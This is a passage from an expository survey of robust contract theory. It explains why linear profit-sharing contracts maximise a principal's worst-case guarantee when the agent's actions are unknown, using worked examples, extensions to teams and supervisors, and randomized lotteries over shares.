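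The principal always earns at least her profit at $Q$. She might earn no more, because the agent might have a free action that produces the distribution behind $Q$. Adding a tiny probability of the best-paid output to that distribution is enough to make him strictly prefer the action. One unknown action is enough to produce the worst case, since only the action the agent chooses affects her payoff.

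The point $Q$ also lies exactly at height $U_0(w)$. If it were higher, one could mix in a small chance of zero output. The agent would still accept the action, and the principal's profit would be lower, which contradicts the choice of $Q$.

For the bonus of 140, the plotted points are (0, 0), (100, 0) and (200, 140), and the hull is the triangle between them. The agent insists on expected pay, the height on the plot, of at least 10. Subject to that, profit is lowest on the triangle's upper edge at a height of 10, where expected output is about 14.3 and expected profit is about 4.3.

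**Drawing the line.** Because $Q$ is on the boundary of the hull, there is a straight line through it that has the whole hull on or below it. This is called a support line. Write it as $\alpha y+\beta$. Carroll shows that for the contracts that matter its slope $\alpha$ is between 0 and 1. Since the curve lies on or below the line, $w(y)\leq\alpha y+\beta$ at every output, which rearranges to

$$y-w(y)\ \geq\ \lambda\,w(y)+\kappa,\qquad \lambda=\frac{1-\alpha}{\alpha},\quad \kappa=-\frac{\beta}{\alpha}.$$

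For any action the agent might choose, the principal's expected profit is at least $\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_F[w(y)]+\kappa$, and therefore at least $\lambda\,U_0(w)+\kappa$. At $Q$ it equals the second bound, so $G(w)=\lambda\,U_0(w)+\kappa$.

A nonlinear contract thus gets its guarantee in the same way as a linear one. The principal knows only a lower bound on the agent's payoff, and she needs a linear relation between his pay and her profit to turn that bound into a lower bound on her own payoff. With a nonlinear contract, this relation is an inequality that is strict at some outputs.

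**Using the line as a contract.** Now let the principal offer $w'(y)=\alpha y+\beta$. It never pays less than $w$, which is never negative, so it respects limited liability. It satisfies the relation above with equality. And since it pays at least as much as $w$ at every output, the agent's known actions are worth at least as much to him. Putting these facts together gives

$$G(w')\ \geq\ \lambda\,U_0(w')+\kappa\ \geq\ \lambda\,U_0(w)+\kappa\ =\ G(w).$$

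The principal can gain by paying more. In the example, the line is the triangle's upper edge, $w'(y)=0.7y$, which differs from the bonus contract only in paying the agent 70 for an output of 100. This costs the principal nothing in the old worst case, since the gamble never produces 100. But it raises what the agent nets from regular work from 10 to 45, and he will now reject any gamble that pays him less than that. Her guarantee rises from $\tfrac37\times 10\approx 4.3$ to $\tfrac37\times 45\approx 19.3$.

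**Dropping the constant.** The line's intercept $\beta$ cannot be negative. The agent receives $\beta$ whatever he produces, so it doesn't affect his choice of action. Removing it saves the principal $\beta$ and leaves the linear contract $\alpha y$. If the line were $0.7y+2$, for instance, she could drop the flat wage of 2. The principal then only has to choose the best share, which exists because the bound $(1-\alpha)U_0/\alpha$, suitably extended to a share of zero, varies continuously with the share.

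The theorem doesn't rule out a nonlinear contract that ties with the best linear one. Carroll shows that a tie is impossible if every known action other than idleness has some chance of producing each output, as regular work does. Without that condition, ties can occur. If regular work yielded only 0 or 200, each half the time, the principal could pay 100 for an output of 200 and nothing for an output of 100, and still be guaranteed 25.

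### Two other proofs

Kambhampati, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Randomization and the Robustness of Linear Contracts*, derive the same result from linear programming. Suppose there are finitely many outputs $y_1,\dots,y_n$, and the contract pays $w_i$ for output $y_i$. To find the worst case, one chooses probabilities $\pi_i$ and a cost $c\geq0$ that minimise the principal's profit $\sum_i\pi_i(y_i-w_i)$, subject to the agent being willing to take the action, $\sum_i\pi_iw_i-c\geq U_0(w)$. This is a linear program, so it has a dual problem with the same optimal value:

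$$\max_{\lambda\geq0,\ \mu}\ \lambda\,U_0(w)+\mu\quad\text{subject to}\quad \lambda w_i+\mu\leq y_i-w_i\ \text{ for every } i.$$

The constraints are the support-line inequality again, with $\mu$ in place of $\kappa$. Raising each $w_i$ until its constraint holds with equality produces the affine contract $w'$, and the argument continues as before. The multiplier $\lambda$ measures how much the principal's guarantee rises when the agent's known actions become worth one more unit to him. Kambhampati and colleagues remark that the two proofs are the same at a deeper level. They also assume that an indifferent agent picks the action the principal likes least. This assumption changes the guarantee of a contract that never pays, but not the guarantee of any contract that gives the agent a positive share.

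Carroll's appendix contains a faster argument, suggested by Lucas Maestri. It uses the share that pays the agent the same on average as $w$ does for the known action he would choose under $w$. The bonus of 140 pays 35 on average for regular work, which yields 100, so the matching share is 35 per cent.

If the agent responds to this share with an action that yields 100 or more on average, the principal keeps at least 65, which is what the bonus leaves her when he does regular work. If his action yields only 30 on average, she keeps 19.5. Under the bonus, he might have had available a diluted form of regular work at the same cost as that action, with a 30 per cent chance of the usual lottery over outputs and a 70 per cent chance of nothing. It would pay him 10.5 on average, the same as 35 per cent of 30, and would also leave the principal 19.5. So the share cannot leave her with less than the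 bonus might have.

In this example, if the agent does regular work, the 35 per cent share and the bonus both pay him 35 and leave the principal 65. But the share guarantees her 18.6, while the bonus guarantees only 4.3. A principal who planned to offer the bonus could therefore switch to the share without losing anything in the case she planned for.

Carroll prefers the support-line argument as his main proof because it extends more easily, for instance to contracts that depend on several observed variables. Liu adapts Maestri's construction to a principal who hires a series of agents and learns from what each one does.

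### The best share

Take one known action with expected output $\mathbb{E}[y]$ and cost $c$. A share $\alpha$ guarantees the principal

$$\frac{1-\alpha}{\alpha}\big(\alpha\,\mathbb{E}[y]-c\big)=\mathbb{E}[y]+c-\alpha\,\mathbb{E}[y]-\frac{c}{\alpha}.$$

A larger share leaves her with less of each unit of output. But it also makes the known action worth more to the agent, so an unknown action has to yield more before it can tempt him away. Setting the derivative $-\mathbb{E}[y]+c/\alpha^2$ to zero gives

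$$\alpha^*=\sqrt{\frac{c}{\mathbb{E}[y]}}\qquad\text{and}\qquad G^*=\left(\sqrt{\mathbb{E}[y]}-\sqrt{c}\right)^2.$$

For regular work, the best share is $\sqrt{25/100}=1/2$ and the guarantee is $(10-5)^2=25$. The table compares it with other contracts.

| Contract | Agent's net payoff from regular work | Principal's guarantee | Her profit if he does regular work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% share | 0 | 0 | 75 |
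| 35% share | 10 | 18.6 | 65 |
| 50% share | 25 | 25 | 50 |
| 70% share | 45 | 19.3 | 30 |
| Bonus of 100 at 200 | 0 | 0 | 75 |
| Bonus of 140 at 200 | 10 | 4.3 | 65 |
| Bonus of 58 at 100 or more | 18.5 | 13.4 | 56.5 |

Carroll's short 2013 letter, *Robust Incentives for Effort*, illustrates the idea with a known action that yields 90 on average and costs 10. A one-third share nets the agent 20 from this action and guarantees the principal 40. The formula gives one third as the best share here, since $\sqrt{10/90}=1/3$.

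If the principal knows several actions, she bases the share on the one with the largest $\sqrt{\mathbb{E}[y]}-\sqrt{c}$, which may not be the one with the largest surplus. Suppose she also knew of a light job that costs the agent 1 and yields 49 on average. Its surplus is 48, compared with 75 from regular work, but its guarantee is $(7-1)^2=36$, with a share of only one seventh. At that share, regular work would pay the agent about 14, less than it costs him, so she would give up on getting him to do it. Encouraging costly work takes a large share, which she has to pay even if the agent does something else.

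If the action with the largest difference costs the agent nothing, the best share is zero. The guarantee then depends on an unpaid agent choosing to be productive. Kambhampati and colleagues note that a principal who does not want to depend on this can offer a very small share and get almost the same guarantee.

### What the guarantee costs

If the principal were certain that regular work and idleness were the agent's only options, she could keep the entire surplus of 75 by paying him just enough to cover his cost of 25 on average. A quarter share does this, and so does a bonus of 100 for an output of 200. But either contract leaves him no better off working than idle, so he would switch to any free action that gave him any chance of pay. Both contracts therefore have a guarantee of zero. With the half share, she earns 50 if the agent does regular work, which is 25 less, but she is guaranteed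 at least 25 whatever he does.

With a single known action, the best guarantee is a fraction $(1-\alpha^*)/(1+\alpha^*)$ of that action's surplus, which is one third for regular work. The fraction is large when the action's cost is low relative to its output, and small when the cost is close to the output. If regular work cost only 1, the best share $\alpha^*$ would be 10 per cent and the principal could secure 81 of a surplus of 99. If it cost 81, the best share would be 90 per cent and she could secure only 1 of a surplus of 19.

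Linearity alone does not protect the principal, since a quarter share is linear too. The agent must also gain enough from the known work that an unproductive alternative will not tempt him. Economists often assume that the principal knows the technology and then restrict her to linear contracts to keep the mathematics manageable. Carroll warns that his theorem does not justify this practice, because the best share under a known technology generally differs from the robust one. In this example, the best share under the known technology is 25 per cent and the robust share is 50 per cent.

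The same calculation applies to the employer whose output was worth 0, 1 or 7. Hard work yields 6 on average at a cost of 2, and moderate work yields 4 at a cost of 1. The difference between the square roots of average output and cost is larger for hard work, at about 1.04, than for moderate work, at 1, so the robust contract is a share of $\sqrt{2/6}$, or about 58 per cent. It guarantees her 1.07, compared with 0.67 under her textbook-optimal bonus of 3.

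If her table of actions is complete, the robust share earns her 2.54. The best linear contract for that table earns her 3, as Dütting and colleagues calculate, and the bonus of 3.1 earns her 3.5. If the agent also has the free shortcut, he still works hard under the robust share, because hard work nets him 1.46 and the shortcut only 0.81. She therefore still earns 2.54, compared with 0.78 under the bonus.

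## Which assumptions the linear-contract result needs

Carroll's theorem assumes that the principal cannot charge the agent, that the agent may have almost any action available that the principal doesn't know about, and that both are risk-neutral and agree on how likely each action is to produce each outcome. Relaxing some of these assumptions changes only the agent's share of output, while relaxing others makes a different contract best or leaves the principal with no guarantee.

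### Limited liability

Suppose the agent can pay the principal when output is low, and will sign any contract on which he expects at least to break even. The principal can then sell him the firm for a fixed price and let him keep all the output. In the running example, regular work creates a surplus of 75, so he will pay up to 75, and she collects that amount whatever he does next. No contract can guarantee her more, because regular work may be the best action he has. Limited liability rules out this sale, since he would owe her 75 even when output is zero.

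Carroll points out that the minimum payment to the agent does not have to be zero. If it is some other constant, positive or negative, the best contract adds that constant to a share of output. Applied to an agent who can afford to pay a fee up front, his results give the following contracts:

| Most the agent can pay | Best share | Fee | Principal's guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0 | 25 |
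| 25 | 50% | 25 | 50 |
| 50 | 75% | 50 | 66.7 |
| 75 | 100% | 75 | 75 |

The agent will sign for a half share as long as the fee is no more than 25. Above that, the principal has to raise the agent's share as the fee rises, and the share reaches 100 percent at a fee of 75.

A good outside offer also raises the share. Suppose limited liability holds, but the agent will sign only if he expects to net 35. The half share nets him 25. The principal could add a flat wage of 10, but that would cut her guarantee to 15. If she instead raises the share to 60 per cent, he also nets 35 but she is guaranteed 23.3, because the larger share makes him reject more of the unproductive alternatives. Carroll proves that some linear contract is always optimal when the agent has such an outside offer.

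### The range of unknown actions

The theorem holds even if the agent has only one action unknown to the principal, as long as that action could be almost anything. If the principal can rule out the worst possibilities, a nonlinear contract may be better.

Antić (2021), in *Contracting with Unknown Technologies*, shows this with an investor and an entrepreneur whose project can earn 0, 1/2 or 1. Effort $e$, between 0 and 1, costs the entrepreneur $e^2/2$. The project then earns 1/2 with probability $2e/3$ and 1 with probability $e^2/3$. The investor requires an expected return of 1/48, and the entrepreneur wants the contract that is best for him while providing that return. The last two columns show what happens if the entrepreneur turns out to have only the known technology.

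| Other technologies the investor considers possible | Her payment if profit is 1/2 | If 1 | His effort | His payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.03 | 0 | 0.93 | 0.145 |
| Any | 0.125 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.063 |
| Only those that earn something at least 1/6 of the time | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0.60 | 0.075 |

The first contract motivates the entrepreneur well, but it pays the investor nothing if he has a better technology that makes a profit of 1 very likely. The second is a 25 per cent equity stake, the linear contract of Carroll's theorem. The third is a debt of 1/8, which gives her the required return because she collects it at least one time in six. Without that minimum probability, the same debt would guarantee her only about half of what she needs, because the entrepreneur might have a free gamble that earned 1 about 9 per cent of the time and otherwise nothing.

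In Antić's general model, the efficient contract depends on the worst distribution of profit that the investor considers possible. If that distribution is no worse than the starting point of the known technology, debt is efficient. If it gives zero profit for certain, equity is efficient. In intermediate cases, the efficient contract can be a mixture of debt and equity known as participating preferred equity.

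Carroll's own model also puts a floor of zero on the agent's cost of any action. An action has a negative cost if he enjoys it or can use it to take something for himself. Suppose these private benefits could be worth up to 10 in the running example. The agent might then choose an unknown action for 10 less in pay than he would otherwise need, which affects the principal as if regular work cost him 35 instead of 25. The best share rises from 50 to 59 per cent and her guarantee falls from 25 to 16.7. If private benefits could reach 75, the entire surplus from regular work, no contract would guarantee her anything. Carroll therefore says that the model does not suit cases where the agent might steal all the output.

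One objection is that the worst cases in the model involve output that costs the agent nothing to produce. Suppose the principal knows that an action with average output $x$ costs at least $x^2/800$. With a half share of output, the agent will choose an unknown action only if $x/2-x^2/800$ is at least 25, which requires an average output of at least 58.6. The principal's guarantee therefore rises from 25 to 29.3. Carroll shows that a linear contract is still best when the lower bound on cost is a convex function of average output.

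He also allows the bound to depend on the averages of other variables the principal can observe. A firm might see how many customers a salesman visits as well as how much he sells, and know that visits take effort. The best contract is then affine in everything observed, so it pays a fixed rate per unit of sales, a fixed rate per visit, and a constant. Some of the rates may be negative. The same result can produce a contract that is not linear in output. Suppose the principal sees only output, but knows that producing a steady output takes a lot of effort and that an erratic output with the same average may take less. The variance of $y$ depends on the averages of $y$ and $y^2$, so $y^2$ acts as a second observed variable, and the best contract is quadratic in output.

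### Risk aversion and beliefs

According to Carroll, if the parties are not risk-neutral but have known utility functions, the best contract is affine in utility, meaning that a straight line relates the principal's utility to the agent's. The agent's share of the money can then vary with output. Suppose the principal is risk-neutral, the agent's utility from a wage $w$ is $\sqrt{w}$, and the contract sets $y-w=10\sqrt{w}$, where $y$ is output. The agent then receives about 38 for an output of 100 and 100 for an output of 200, so his share rises from about 38 to 50 per cent.

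The model also assumes that the principal and the agent agree on the probabilities of output under each action. Dumav and Khan's *Moral Hazard, Uncertain Technologies, and Linear Contracts* drops this assumption. In their model, both parties have only imprecise information about these probabilities, and the agent's information is at least as precise as the principal's. If each party judges a contract by its worst case, linear contracts remain optimal because they align the two parties' pessimistic expectations.

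In *Simple Incentives and Diverse Beliefs* (Rosenthal 2025), the principal instead knows every action the agent has. The two agree on the average output of each action, but she does not know what else he believes about the distribution of output. In one example, output lies between 0 and 160. Low effort yields 40 on average and costs nothing, medium effort yields 80 and costs 5, and high effort yields 120 and costs 20. The principal believes that each effort level produces its average output with certainty.

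Giving the agent a 3/8 share of output makes high effort worthwhile for him whatever he believes, because his expected pay depends only on average output. This leaves the principal with 75. She can do better by giving him all output above 80 and nothing below it. If he then chooses medium effort, she expects output of 80 and pays nothing. If he chooses high effort, she expects 120 and pays 40, so she keeps 80 either way. An agent who is optimistic about low effort might believe it yields 160 a quarter of the time, but he would then expect to earn only 20 from it, which is no more than he nets from high effort even under his most cautious beliefs.

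This contract would fail if output could reach 250. The agent might believe that low effort yields 250 with probability 0.16, which would earn him 27.2 on average and could tempt him away from high effort. When output can go that high, the 3/8 share is optimal. Rosenthal proves that the best contract in this setting always has the form $\max(\alpha y+\beta,0)$, and that it is linear if the range of possible outputs is wide enough compared with the range of averages.

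### Noise that the agent sees first

Another attraction of linear contracts is that they reward each extra unit of output equally. In *Robust Contracting with Additive Noise*, Carroll and Meng (2016) asked whether this property alone can justify them. In their model, output is the agent's effort plus a random shock, and the agent sees the shock before he chooses his effort. He can no longer choose among arbitrary gambles. The principal knows the cost of effort, but all she knows about the shock's distribution is that it has mean zero and a lower bound.

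Suppose effort $x$ costs $x^2/200$ over the relevant range, and the shock is never below −20. The best linear contract pays 40 per cent of the amount by which output exceeds −20. The agent chooses an effort of 40 whatever the shock, and the principal keeps 16 on average. She can double this by paying nothing for output up to 20 and 80 per cent of everything above it. The agent then chooses an effort of 80, again whatever the shock. His pay averages 48, and she keeps 32.

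The flat segment saves money because an agent who exerts the intended effort never produces an output low enough to fall on it. After the worst shock, the linear contract still leaves him a surplus, while the contract with the flat segment pays him 32, exactly his cost of effort, so he is just willing to work.

This contract is optimal because the principal does not know an upper limit on the shock. If she knows one, the best contract induces more effort after better shocks. If shocks have no lower limit, she cannot guarantee any profit from inducing effort. Carroll and Meng concede that the argument seems to depend on a very particular combination of assumptions.

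### Menus and past data

The agent knows his technology, so the principal might hope to learn about it by offering him a choice of contracts. If she could observe the technology before choosing a contract, she could always beat her guarantee of 25. For example, the half share does badly when the agent has a free action that yields 51 on average. If she knew he had it, she could offer a tiny share and keep almost all of the 51.

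But the agent will not reveal this action by accepting a tiny share when the half share is on the same menu. Carroll's proof that menus do not help generalises this point. Take any menu, and let $w_0$ be the contract the agent would pick from it if he had only the known actions. Suppose that when the principal offers $w_0$ alone, some unknown action tempts the agent and leaves her with less than the menu guarantees. Now give the same agent the whole menu. He can still pick $w_0$ and take that action, so he will switch to another contract only if it is at least as good for him. No contract on the menu makes the known actions worth more to him than $w_0$ does, so he still takes the unknown action, and his pay for it is at least as high as before. The principal therefore earns no more than she did under $w_0$, which contradicts the menu's guarantee. (Drawing a contract at random can raise the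 guarantee.)

A linear contract alone may not be best if the principal can also limit what the agent does. In a companion paper, Carroll considers an expert who gathers information and then makes a decision for the principal, who knows only some of the ways he can gather it. Under some conditions, the best contract pays the expert a share of the resulting value but restricts which decisions he can make.

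A principal may also know how agents responded to earlier contracts without knowing what their actions cost. Antić and Georgiadis (2024), in *Robust Contracts*, find that she should then mix the contracts she has tried with one that gives the agent the entire output. If she has tried only one contract, she should keep it. For example, if that contract paid a 30 per cent share, a higher share would cost her more and might not raise output, while a lower one might lead the agent to stop working.

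*Data Driven Contract Design* (Burkett, 2024) presents joint work with Rosenthal on a similar problem. The principal considers every technology that could explain how a population of identical agents responded to past contracts. Her best contract is either one of those contracts or a mixture of them with a share of output added. Rosenthal describes another of their joint papers, in which the agent is unsure of his own technology and insists on a contract that makes the recommended effort unambiguously in his interest. The best contracts are then coarse, such as a bonus for passing a threshold.

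### Supervisors, partners and teams

If the principal hires a firm instead of a person, it is less clear how her contract affects what the firm does. Walton and Carroll leave the organisation of this counterparty open and describe only its possible responses. Let $\Phi(w)$ be the set of output distributions that the principal thinks might result from contract $w$. They impose two conditions:

- **Richness.** If $F$ is in $\Phi(w)$, and $F'$ has the same average output and at least as high an average payment under $w$, then $F'$ is also in $\Phi(w)$.
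- **Responsiveness.** Suppose $F$ is not in $\Phi(w)$. If a new contract $w'$ pays at least as much as $w$ on average for every distribution in $\Phi(w)$, and no more than $w$ for $F$, then $F$ is not in $\Phi(w')$.

Together these conditions imply that, for any contract $w$, some linear contract has at least as high a guarantee. The proof starts from the worst case under $w$, which by Richness has the lowest average output and the highest ratio of pay to output. It then constructs the linear contract that pays this ratio at every output. This linear contract pays at least as much as $w$ for the more productive responses that were possible under $w$, and no more than the counterparty could have earned under $w$ by producing less. By Responsiveness, average output cannot fall below its worst case under $w$. For the bonus of 140 in the running example, this construction gives the same 70 per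 cent share as the support line.

Both conditions hold for a single agent. Walton and Carroll also apply them to a principal who hires a supervisor, who hires a worker. If the supervisor knows everything the worker can do, a linear contract is optimal for the principal. It is also optimal if the supervisor may know more than the principal but is still unsure what the worker can do, and chooses the worker's contract by its guarantee. But if the supervisor knows exactly what the principal knows, the principal can predict the worker's contract. Responsiveness then fails, and a nonlinear contract can be better. Walton and Carroll prove a partial converse. Under a stronger form of Richness, if Responsiveness fails between contracts that are not obviously bad, a nonlinear contract beats every linear one for some way the principal could value the outcomes.

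In Carroll and Bolte's *Robust contracting under double moral hazard* (2023), the principal has to exert effort as well as the agent. A franchisor, for example, has to maintain the brand while the franchisee runs the shop. There is no limited liability, but selling the firm outright to the agent no longer works, because a franchisor without a stake in the revenue would stop maintaining the brand. In the simplest version, the principal chooses whether to supply a costly input that production requires. The best contract charges the agent a fixed fee and gives him the largest share of revenue that still leaves the principal willing to supply the input.

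Suppose the input costs the principal 13.75 in the running example. With an 80 per cent share, the agent nets 55 from regular work, so he will not choose an action that yields less than 68.75 on average. Her 20 per cent is then worth at least 13.75, which covers the input, and she can charge him a fee of 55. If she has several inputs to choose from and the agent can predict exactly how she will choose, a nonlinear contract may be better because it can commit her to a costlier input. Carroll and Bolte recover the linear result by adding enough uncertainty about her choices as well.

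Marku, Ocampo Diaz and Tondji have extended the worst-case approach to common agency, where several principals contract with one agent. Each principal has a lower bound only on the agent's total earnings from all of them, so the same reasoning as in the theorem leads her to tie her own profit linearly to that total.

When there are several agents, they may work against one another. Dai and Toikka (2022), in *Robust Incentives for Teams*, show that robust contracts have to align the agents' interests. A 2017 draft of the paper gives the example of two salesmen who compete for a bonus of 40, which they split if they tie. Each may have a way, unknown to the principal, of taking credit for the other's sales without effort. A salesman who does this is certain to win the bonus if his colleague does ordinary work, but if both do it, nothing gets sold. If both did ordinary work, at least one would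 expect to earn no more than 20 and could get 40 by switching. His colleague would then earn nothing unless he switched too. In the only equilibrium, both take credit, and the principal pays the bonus even though nothing is sold.

Dai and Toikka find similar races to the bottom whenever agents can prefer different outcomes. Under mild conditions on the known technology, a contract has a positive guarantee only if each agent's pay rises linearly with every other agent's. This rules out rewarding individual performance separately, even if the principal can measure it. The principal can then fix each agent's share of total pay, and Carroll's argument, applied to the total, makes the whole contract linear in the value of the team's output. If the agents must divide all of that value among themselves, each gets a fixed share of it.

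Agents paid fixed shares of output are still tempted to let others do the work. Suppose two partners split output equally and know how to produce 100 on average at a cost of 12.5 each. Each nets half the output minus his own cost, so any change of action that benefits him also raises output minus twice the partners' total cost. A pair of actions that maximizes this quantity is therefore an equilibrium. The known work brings it to 100 − 50 = 50, so some equilibrium has average output of at least 50. If the known work cost them 25 each, the quantity would be zero and the argument would give no positive guarantee, even though the work creates a surplus of 50. Dai and Toikka prove that a positive guarantee exists only if the known technology is productive enough, which they check by inflating the agents' costs in a similar way.

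These results allow for agents who can help or sabotage one another in any way. Kambhampati (2024), in *Robust performance evaluation of independent agents*, studies a principal who knows that the agents cannot affect each other's output. The robust contract still bases each agent's pay partly on the other's results. When the agents are alike and each either succeeds or fails, it pays each agent more if the other succeeds, though not in proportion to the team's total output.

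## Randomizing over linear contracts

Carroll's theorem compares contracts that the principal fixes in advance, but a principal who draws the contract at random can do better. Kambhampati (2022), in *Randomization is Optimal in the Robust Principal-Agent Problem*, proved that if a best fixed contract gives the agent a positive share of output, choosing between that share and a slightly smaller one with equal probability has a strictly higher guarantee. In the running example, the best fixed contract is the half share, which guarantees 25, so a lottery can guarantee more than 25. Kambhampati's proof left open what the best lottery looks like and whether it uses linear contracts.

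### A draw between two shares

Regular work yields 100 on average and costs the agent 25. Suppose the principal tosses a coin to choose between a 50 and a 30 per cent share, shows the agent the result, and lets him choose his action. Theorists describe the worst case as the choice of an imaginary opponent, called nature, who picks the agent's technology to hurt the principal. Nature knows the odds but must pick before the coin lands.

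If the principal offered only the half share, the worst case would be a free action that yields slightly more than 50, which would leave her with 25. If she offered only the 30 per cent share, the worst case would be a free action that yields slightly more than 16.7, which would leave her with 11.7. But if the agent has both actions, he takes the better one even when the 30 per cent share comes up, because both are free and the better one pays him three times as much. He produces 50 under either share, so the principal keeps 25 half the time and 35 the other half, or 30 on average.

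Nature can try to make the agent choose different actions under the two shares by making the better action costly. If that action costs him 5, it has to yield 60 to attract him at a half share. At a 30 per cent share it then nets him 13, so a free action that yields 43.3 is enough to draw him away. The principal keeps 30 in the first case and 30.3 in the second, slightly better for her than before. No other technology brings her average below 30.

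The agent has to see the result of the toss before he acts. If he had to act before seeing it, two risk-neutral parties would treat the lottery as a fixed 40 per cent share, which guarantees only 22.5. Kambhampati notes that without limited liability, no lottery can beat selling the firm to the agent.

### Why every contract in the lottery can be linear

Kambhampati and colleagues showed that, in any lottery over finitely many contracts, one can replace each contract with a linear one and keep the same probabilities without lowering the guarantee.

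Suppose the lottery offers contract $w_t$ with probability $p_t$. To find the worst case, nature designs an action $(F_t,c_t)$ for each contract, subject to two kinds of constraint:

$$\mathbb{E}_{F_t}[w_t]-c_t\geq U_0(w_t),\qquad \mathbb{E}_{F_t}[w_t]-c_t\geq \mathbb{E}_{F_s}[w_t]-c_s\ \text{ for every } s\neq t.$$

An agent who draws $w_t$ must prefer the action that nature designed for that contract to every action in the known technology and to the actions designed for the other contracts. With a single contract, only the first constraint remains, and the support-line argument applies as before.

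The second constraint complicates that argument. If an agent who holds contract $s$ is indifferent between his own action and the one meant for contract $t$, then $w_s$ enters the bound on $w_t$, and the bound may not be linear unless every such $w_s$ is already linear. The proof therefore has to start from a contract whose bound doesn't depend on any other contract, and there would be no such contract if the dependencies formed a cycle.

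Kambhampati and colleagues use a swapping argument to rule out circular dependence among the contracts. Suppose two contracts are equally likely, and an agent who holds either one would slightly prefer the action meant for the other. If nature swapped the two actions, average output would stay the same but the agent would get more of it and the principal less, so the original actions were not the worst case. The full proof loosens the constraints slightly to create this strict preference, then removes the slack. At least one nonlinear contract therefore depends only on linear contracts or on none. Replacing it with a linear contract and repeating the argument eventually makes every contract in the lottery linear.

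### The best lottery over shares

At a share of $\alpha$, the known actions are worth $U_0(\alpha)$ to the agent. In the running example, this is $100\alpha-25$ for shares above 25 per cent and zero for smaller ones, since he can stay idle. The highest guarantee that any lottery can achieve is

$$\bar v=\max_{0\leq\alpha\leq1}\ \frac{U_0(\alpha)}{-\ln(1-\alpha)}.$$

If the maximum is at a positive share $\alpha^*$, the principal achieves it by randomly drawing a share between 0 and $\alpha^*$. The probability that the share is at most $\alpha$ is $\ln(1-\alpha)/\ln(1-\alpha^*)$. The density is proportional to $1/(1-\alpha)$, so larger shares are more likely.

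To see why it works, fix any technology and let $e(\alpha)$ be the average output that the agent produces at share $\alpha$. A small increase in his share raises his best payoff by $e(\alpha)$ times the increase. At a share of zero he earns nothing, so his payoff there is at most zero. His payoff at $\alpha^*$ is therefore at most the integral of $e(\alpha)$ from 0 to $\alpha^*$. It is also at least $U_0(\alpha^*)$, because he can always fall back on the known actions. The principal keeps $(1-\alpha)e(\alpha)$ at each share, and the density cancels the factor $1-\alpha$:

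$$\int_0^{\alpha^*}(1-\alpha)\,e(\alpha)\,\frac{d\alpha}{(1-\alpha)(-\ln(1-\alpha^*))}=\frac{\int_0^{\alpha^*}e(\alpha)\,d\alpha}{-\ln(1-\alpha^*)}\geq\frac{U_0(\alpha^*)}{-\ln(1-\alpha^*)}.$$

As with a fixed share, a lower bound on the agent's payoff implies a lower bound on the principal's. The density plays the same role as the $1/p$ density from which the regret-minimising seller drew her random price.

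For regular work, $\alpha^*$ is about 0.618 and the guarantee rises from 25 to 38.2. The agent's share averages 36 per cent, and he gets more than half of output in 28 per cent of draws.

This extra protection lowers the principal's earnings if regular work and idleness turn out to be the agent's only options. In that case, the half share earns her 50, while the lottery earns her only its guarantee of 38.2, because in 30 per cent of draws the share is too small to cover the agent's cost and he stays idle.

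Kambhampati and colleagues give an example in which the agent gains too. The principal knows of one action that yields 4 and costs 1, and of another that yields 5/4 for free. Her best fixed contract offers the agent almost nothing and guarantees her 5/4 from the free action. The best lottery again draws shares up to about 0.618 and guarantees 1.530. Almost every draw gives the agent a larger share than the fixed contract would, so he is better off and never chooses a less productive action than he would under that contract. In Kambhampati's original argument, by contrast, the principal gains because she sometimes pays less for the same worst-case output.

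The value of the lottery depends on how costly the known work is. In the table, the known work always yields 100 on average:

| Cost of known work | Best fixed share | Its guarantee | Highest share in the lottery | Lottery's guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 81 | 13.8% | 86.2 |
| 25 | 50% | 25 | 61.8% | 38.2 |
| 81 | 90% | 1 | 95.3% | 4.7 |
| 99 | 99.5% | 0.0025 | 99.9% | 0.13 |

In the last row the lottery guarantees about 52 times as much as the best fixed share, and the ratio grows without limit as the cost approaches 100. When the work is barely worth doing, the agent gains from it only if his share is close to 100 per cent. At a fixed share of 99.5 per cent, the principal is guaranteed only 0.005 for each unit that the agent nets from the known work. In a lottery that goes up to the same share, the factor is $1/(-\ln 0.005)$, or 0.19, because nature would lose the agent at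 the highest share unless it left him productive at lower shares as well. The ratio overstates the gain, though, since the lottery still guarantees only 0.13 out of a surplus of 1.

### The technology that holds her to 38.2

To show that no lottery does better, Kambhampati and colleagues construct a technology against which no contract earns more than $\bar v$. In the running example, the agent can produce 38.2 for free and can produce more at an increasing cost, up to regular work itself:

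| Agent's share | Average output he chooses | His cost | Principal keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 38.2 | 0 | 38.2 |
| 25% | 51.0 | 1.7 | 38.2 |
| 50% | 76.5 | 11.7 | 38.2 |
| 61.8% | 100 | 25 | 38.2 |

A larger share makes the agent more productive, by exactly enough to leave the principal where she was.

Nonlinear contracts do not help her either. Suppose some contract leads the agent to produce 76.5 on average. He could instead mix in a small chance of producing nothing, and at this level each unit of average output he gives up saves him half a unit of cost. If his pay averaged less than half of output, he would save more in cost than he lost in pay. Since he doesn't do this, his pay must average at least half of output, so the principal keeps at most 38.2. The same reasoning applies at every other level of output.

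The same technology shows that drawing a menu of contracts at random is no better for the principal than drawing a single contract. The principal gets at most 38.2, whichever contract the agent picks from the menu.

Kambhampati and colleagues conclude that the principal does not need to commit to the lottery either. Every share in the lottery earns her the same against the worst-case technology, so she has no reason to discard a result and draw again. Her indifference depends on her continuing to expect that technology. If she draws a 20 per cent share and then judges it by its own guarantee, which is zero, she would rather offer a half share.

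### One linear contract or many

Kambhampati and colleagues note that their lottery is simple in some respects, since the agent only ever receives a linear contract and a single number, $\alpha^*$, describes the whole lottery. They also note that the principal now draws from a continuum of contracts, which is harder to call simple.

A lottery over a finite set of evenly spaced shares, rather than a continuum, can come close to the optimum but never quite reach it. In an earlier version of the paper, Kambhampati and colleagues derived the best such lottery. In the running example, a draw among six shares, from 10 to 60 per cent in steps of 10, guarantees 35.2. The probabilities rise from 11 per cent for the smallest share to 25 per cent for the largest. With steps of one percentage point, the guarantee is 37.9.

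The result supports paying the agent in proportion to output, but it no longer supports offering one particular share for certain. This makes it harder to explain real linear contracts, which fix a single share. One must also assume that the principal doesn't regard a lottery as protection or has some reason outside the model to avoid one. Kambhampati and colleagues mention that a lottery can also describe how shares are distributed across a population. A firm with many agents could assign them different shares at random, though it might then have to justify giving one person twice the share of another in the same job.

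### When a lottery is a hedge

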